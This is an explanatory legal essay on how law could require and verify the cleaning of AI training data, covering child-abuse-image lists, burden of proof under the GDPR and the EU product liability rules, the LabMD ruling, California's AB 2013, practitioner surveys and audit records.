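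The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting child abuse images in automatically collected data. Nobody could sue a developer or data collector for doing this work in line with the framework. The protection would not cover intentional misconduct, recklessness or gross negligence.

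This shield covers only the work of detecting, removing and reporting, so it would not clearly protect a developer that followed the framework, missed an image and trained on it. It bars any "cause of action", a term that normally refers to civil lawsuits, so it is unclear whether it also bars prosecution. A developer worried about criminal charges would want the bill to mention them expressly.

The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* has been in committee since the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Like the AI liability bills, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

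In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would give a defence to authorised testers, such as AI developers and child protection charities, who check whether a model can produce child abuse images. Without this defence, a tester who got a model to produce one could be committing a crime. The defence would require authorisation, so a company couldn't excuse its conduct afterwards by calling it a test.

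The British defence mainly covers testing models, while the American bill covers cleaning data. A country could sensibly adopt both, because a developer that finds its model can produce abuse images still needs a lawful way to search the training data for the cause.

### Lists of known images

The argument for an absolute duty is much stronger for child abuse images than for false medical text or even copyrighted songs. Making these images involved abusing children, and each further copy adds to the violation. Ordinary developers have no legitimate use for them. Whether the owner granted a licence is not an issue, as it can be for songs, and fingerprint lists let software find many of the images without anyone viewing them.

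A law could therefore require that no item in a training set match an up-to-date list of known abuse images. A developer could meet this duty every time, and an inspector could repeat the check. The organisations that hold the lists restrict access to them, partly so that offenders can't use them to test which images would escape detection, so legislators would have to make sure smaller developers could have their data checked too.

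The same approach fails for images that nobody has reported yet, so a developer needs a classifier to find them. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful pictures in an index the size of LAION-5B, the developer would lose nearly six million of them, perhaps including family beach photographs and pictures of childhood skin diseases. A developer facing prison for every missed image might delete all pictures of children, which could make a hospital's diagnostic tool worse at diagnosing them.

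Some developers should accept part of that loss. Thiel recommended keeping pictures of children out of models that also train on adult sexual material, because such a model can combine the two to produce abuse images even if it never trained on one. Removing every illegal picture would not prevent this, so a duty limited to illegal content would omit one of the more useful precautions. The precaution makes sense for a general image generator but not for a tool that diagnoses children and has never trained on pornography.

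The law should probably impose an outcome duty for listed abuse images and a demanding best-efforts duty for unlisted ones, with legal protection for developers that search for these images and report them promptly. Copyright owners could also supply lists of their songs and books, which developers should use to prevent infringing outputs. But a match with a copyright list would be weaker evidence of illegality than a match with a list of abuse images, because the work might be licensed or the passage might be a lawful quotation. A law that barred every copyright match from training data would therefore also remove material that developers may lawfully use.

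## How can a court or regulator tell that enough was done?

An inspector can check whether a training set contains known abuse images by comparing it with a list of them. Effort is harder to check, because the false leaflet could have got past a developer that tested its filters every week or one that never switched them on. A court therefore needs evidence other than the leaflet itself, and the law must specify who has to supply it.

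### Putting the burden on the party with the records

In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One claimant asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail or kidnap her. The agency said it had taken every necessary precaution. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

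On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires "appropriate" security measures. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, the Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate. It reasoned that the GDPR aims to manage risk, not eliminate it, and that letting organisations demonstrate good security would be pointless if they had to prevent every breach.

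That makes it a best-efforts duty, but the organisation that controls the data must prove that it made the effort. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the organisation hadn't done enough. The agency also couldn't escape liability just because criminals had carried out the attack. It had to show that it was in no way responsible, for example by proving that no lapse of its own had caused the harm.

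*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) calls this the first judgment specifically about those requirements. The judgment concerns the security of personal data, so it would not decide a case about a false leaflet. But it allocates the burden of proof much as civil law's softened outcome duty does, and the same approach would suit training data.

The burden of proof can change how much cleaning a developer does. In the $1 billion example, suppose victims can prove negligence in only a quarter of the cases where the developer was careless. Basic cleaning then has an expected cost of $7 million, while enhanced cleaning costs $8 million, so the developer has no reason to upgrade.

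If the developer must instead prove that it took enough care, basic cleaning costs it $22 million when it cannot do so, including expected damages. Enhanced cleaning costs $9 million, including $1 million for record-keeping. Even if courts wrongly rejected those records a quarter of the time, the total would rise to only $11 million, because enhanced cleaning leaves $8 million of expected harm. This rule would mainly hurt developers that clean their data well but document the work badly, such as a small company whose only engineer leaves without handing over the logs.

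A written policy alone would not discharge this burden. The Court of Justice told national judges to identify the risks and then examine whether the measures suited those risks, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Judges must look at how the organisation applied the measures and their practical effect. They can't be required to order an expert report in every case, and they can't treat a favourable report as conclusive. A recent review by an independent public authority may make an expert report unnecessary.

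### What an injured family can demand

Under the EU's new product liability rules, the family must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the company made too little effort. Most of the evidence may be on the company's servers, so Article 9 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The family could start with the chatbot's answer and the hospital's records.

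Disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, so the family couldn't demand every document the company holds. It could ask for the medical sources in the training data and the tests of the filters that checked them. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) adds that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A billion unsorted web pages would be of little use to the family's lawyers. The company can also ask the family for evidence, such as the parent's full conversation with the chatbot.

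Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

A tenfold dose in reply to a simple question might count as an obvious malfunction, and then the family wouldn't need the training data. The rule about broken safety requirements would be more useful against a diagnostic tool, since the AI Act's data-quality duties don't normally cover general chatbots. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

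In complicated cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a possible source of difficulty and excuses claimants from explaining how an AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules do not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a family that sued only the chatbot's developer would have to rely on national law to obtain files from the firm that sold the developer its data. Article 9 also covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that never measured its filter's error rate has no measurement to hand over. But if the law required the product to be able to keep a log and that log is missing, the court presumes the product defective.

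According to a Council of the European Union text on product liability, the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. The Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose and preserve evidence, and presume a breach of duty if the developers refused.

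Under the proposal, a court could also have presumed the causal link if a claimant showed that a high-risk system's training data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria and that this had probably influenced the output. People wrongly refused loans would have gained most, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. They now depend on national rules, under which they may have to prove both what was wrong with the bank's data and how it affected their credit score.

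### An order that nobody could enforce

LabMD was a small American laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file containing the personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and codes for their medical tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided that the laboratory's security was unreasonable and ordered it to maintain a "comprehensive information security program that is reasonably designed" to protect such information.

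A federal appeals court struck down the order in 2018. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat assumed that negligent security could be an unfair practice under the statute. He objected to the order because a company that disobeyed it could face severe penalties, yet a judge could not tell from its wording what counted as disobedience.

In LabMD v. FTC, Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out some security measure, "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC would testify that it does. The order never mentions x, so the trial judge could not find clear and convincing proof that LabMD had violated it. If the trial judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, and the court would end up helping to run the company.

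A narrower order might have survived. Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. Hartzog and Daniel Solove (2018) considered the decision narrow and "far from crippling" for the FTC. *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment, argues that the decision adds to the confusion about the agency's powers and meaningfully constrains them.

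The ruling does not prevent a legislature from requiring "reasonable" care with training data. Courts routinely apply that word in negligence cases, but they apply it to past conduct, and the usual remedy is damages. An order about future conduct has to be more exact. An order to "filter medical text reasonably" would lead to the same dispute between experts. A regulator could instead order the company to test its filter on 3,000 marked documents before each training run, and to train only if the filter catches at least 2,970.

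The burden of proof also helps explain why "appropriate" security was workable in the Bulgarian case while "reasonably designed" security was not in LabMD's. If two equally good experts disagree, the side with the burden loses. In Tjoflat's example, that side was the FTC, while under the GDPR it would be the organisation that held the data. A law could therefore state a general duty of effort, make the developer prove compliance when someone claims damages, and have the regulator set exact requirements before it imposes penalties for breaking an order.

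### Why testing the model is not enough

Many transparency laws require developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares what these laws require with what someone would need in order to check the data. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their data sets. But a regulator would need to inspect the cleaning code to know whether a developer cleaned its data. An auditor would need a large random sample or the whole collection to judge whether the data represents a population.

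Nobody can confirm most of these descriptions by questioning the finished model. Questioning it won't reveal how many documents the developer collected, whether the people in them consented, or what the developer paid the workers who labelled them. It is hard to establish even whether one particular document was in the data. A model may have memorised a text without reproducing it when asked. It may also reproduce, word for word, a passage that was never in its training data, by combining fragments it learned elsewhere. The family therefore couldn't prove that the company had trained on the leaflet just by getting the chatbot to recite it.

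Access to the data doesn't fully solve the problem. A search for the leaflet's exact words would miss a translation or paraphrase containing the same wrong dose. A perfectly representative collection is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. A developer can give under-represented groups more weight during training, and an inspector who looked only at the collection would miss that part of the effort.

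For high-risk systems, the AI Act goes further than California's law. Article 74 gives regulators access to the training data, and to source code if testing and documents are not enough. These powers will matter once the high-risk duties apply, but regulators will need staff who can use them. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

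California named no agency to enforce AB 2013. Its attorney general can probably act under the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI and Google responded with brief, general descriptions of their training data, and Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues thought none of the three descriptions was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. A vague summary can be truthful, so better checking would not help much unless the law also required more useful information.

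### What practitioners say about their own records

Two University of Amsterdam studies released in February 2026 suggest that many organisations would struggle to show what they had done. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten had technical jobs in fields such as banking, health and retail, and four worked in legal and compliance roles at audit firms. The interviews included hypothetical cases, such as a promising data set of unclear origin.

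Several interviewees said they could not fully trace what had happened to data before it reached them. One called traceability "partial at best", and another joked that reconstructing a data set's history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Teams usually wrote their documentation afterwards, and versions kept in different places often conflicted. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. An engineer said the team could show an auditor "what we tested last month", but not what had happened at every step.

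Pressure to deliver also affected the checks. Many interviewees would block a data set of unclear origin, but one interviewee might first run experiments with it to see whether it helped. Some treated legal approval as permission for the team to do what it liked until the next major review. Software recorded that a data set had changed, but not why or whether the change was lawful.

The other study, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers to an anonymous online survey from 185 people in 24 EU countries, recruited mainly through professional contacts who passed the link on. The data quality problems they reported included missing critical values (43%), a lack of documentation (41%) and incorrect values (33%). Half said they verified data for accuracy and reliability. The most common reason for fixing problems, given by 68%,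 was their effect on the model's performance.

People who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of personal data rules, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't, and felt responsible for more aspects. This doesn't show that talking to lawyers causes better practice, since a hospital or bank may both hire more lawyers and train its engineers better.

Neither sample was random, and both included many people from large companies, so the 41% figure may not hold for European developers in general. The interviews relied on people's own accounts of their work. The AI Act's data duties had not yet started to apply, and some teams will improve their records before they do. But the GDPR has required organisations to demonstrate compliance since 2018, so the gaps are not only due to the rules being new. If courts required every developer to prove its care now, some careful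 developers would probably lose because they lack records.

### Which records would help

The most useful records are those a developer's software creates while processing the data, because nobody has to reconstruct them later. Different records of this kind prove different things.

| Record | What it would help prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Origin log, with each document's web address and copying date | Where the leaflet came from, and whether strangers could edit that page | Whether the text was true |
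| Filter versions and settings, with a log of each run | That a particular filter processed this collection | Whether the filter worked well |
| Error estimates from marked test documents | How often the filter misses known kinds of bad text | How it handles text unlike the test |
| List of rejected sources and documents, with reasons | That the developer acted on its checks, and what good material it lost | What it failed to notice |
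| Stored copy of the final collection | Whether the leaflet was in it | Whether the model trained on exactly that copy |

None of these would be enough alone. A court or regulator needs the log to tell whether the company ran the filter or switched it off to save time, and the test result to tell whether the filter catches most false doses or only half of them. Together, the two records come close to proving that the company tried to catch familiar faults.

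Error estimates also give a court the numbers it needs to apply the Hand formula. If a filter misses 30 of 3,000 marked documents, its miss rate on such documents is about 1%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. If another filter misses only three of the 3,000, a judge can weigh its extra cost against the harm it would have prevented. Without an estimate, both sides' experts would have to guess the error rates of software that the company may have replaced years earlier.

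A list of rejected sources can help either side. Suppose the company had excluded the website that first carried the leaflet but later collected a copy from another site. The list would show that the company took false medical text seriously. It would also show that the company knew about this leaflet and did not search for copies, though a search would have taken little effort or money.

A court also needs to know that nobody wrote the records after the accident. Before training starts, a developer can send a regulator a cryptographic hash of the training data file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but the regulator can later use it to confirm that the file is the original. Proving that the model trained on that file and nothing else is harder, and Shen and colleagues leave it for further research.

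### Audits and trade secrets

An auditor with access to the data can check a developer's records for false entries. If the developer had falsified 5% of the entries in its origin log, comparing 60 random entries with the stored pages would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified entry. Audits are therefore much better at exposing widespread neglect or fraud than at finding 250 poisoned documents.

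Developers often object that such access would reveal trade secrets. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and to speak against its will. In its complaint, xAI says the disclosures would give competitors "a roadmap". A developer's choice of sources can have commercial value, so the concern is not frivolous.

However, it is mainly an objection to publication. A regulator can examine the sources in confidence and publish only the result, such as the filter's miss rate. In lawsuits, the EU directive requires courts to have the power to protect trade secrets, and its preamble mentions restricting access to documents and hearings, or providing redacted versions. Such measures protect the developer's methods while letting the family's experts examine them. Everyone else still has to rely on the regulator's competence,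 which is a good reason to publish how the audit worked as well as who passed.

### When honest records help the other side

A developer that keeps good records may be creating evidence for a claimant. If an engineer writes that the medical filter misses 1% of false doses and management releases the model anyway, lawyers for a harmed patient's family will show that message to the court. Shen and colleagues note that complying with AB 2013 can also raise the risk of litigation, so a developer may reasonably prefer to break the disclosure rule. The maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation looks small compared with the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay for piracy.

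Regulators can require companies to keep unflattering documents. The FTC ordered LabMD to retain for five years anything that might "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance. The court vacated the order because its main duty was too vague, not because of this requirement. But a company can retain only what it has written down, and staff who expect trouble may discuss problems by phone or skip a test. Developers may also have their lawyers commission the most worrying tests, hoping to keep the results confidential, since the EU directive protects legal professional privilege.

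Putting the burden of proof on the developer reduces this incentive, because a developer that offers no evidence then loses the case. Requiring specific tests reduces it further. A legislature could also provide that a measured error rate is not by itself proof of fault, which would be fair because a developer that measures its filter's misses is usually more careful than one that doesn't. Similarly, under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence.

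The protection should not cover a developer that ignored a serious fault it had found and could have fixed cheaply. It also should not cover logs of where the data came from or records of filter runs, because the family may need them to find out whether the company checked the leaflet at all.
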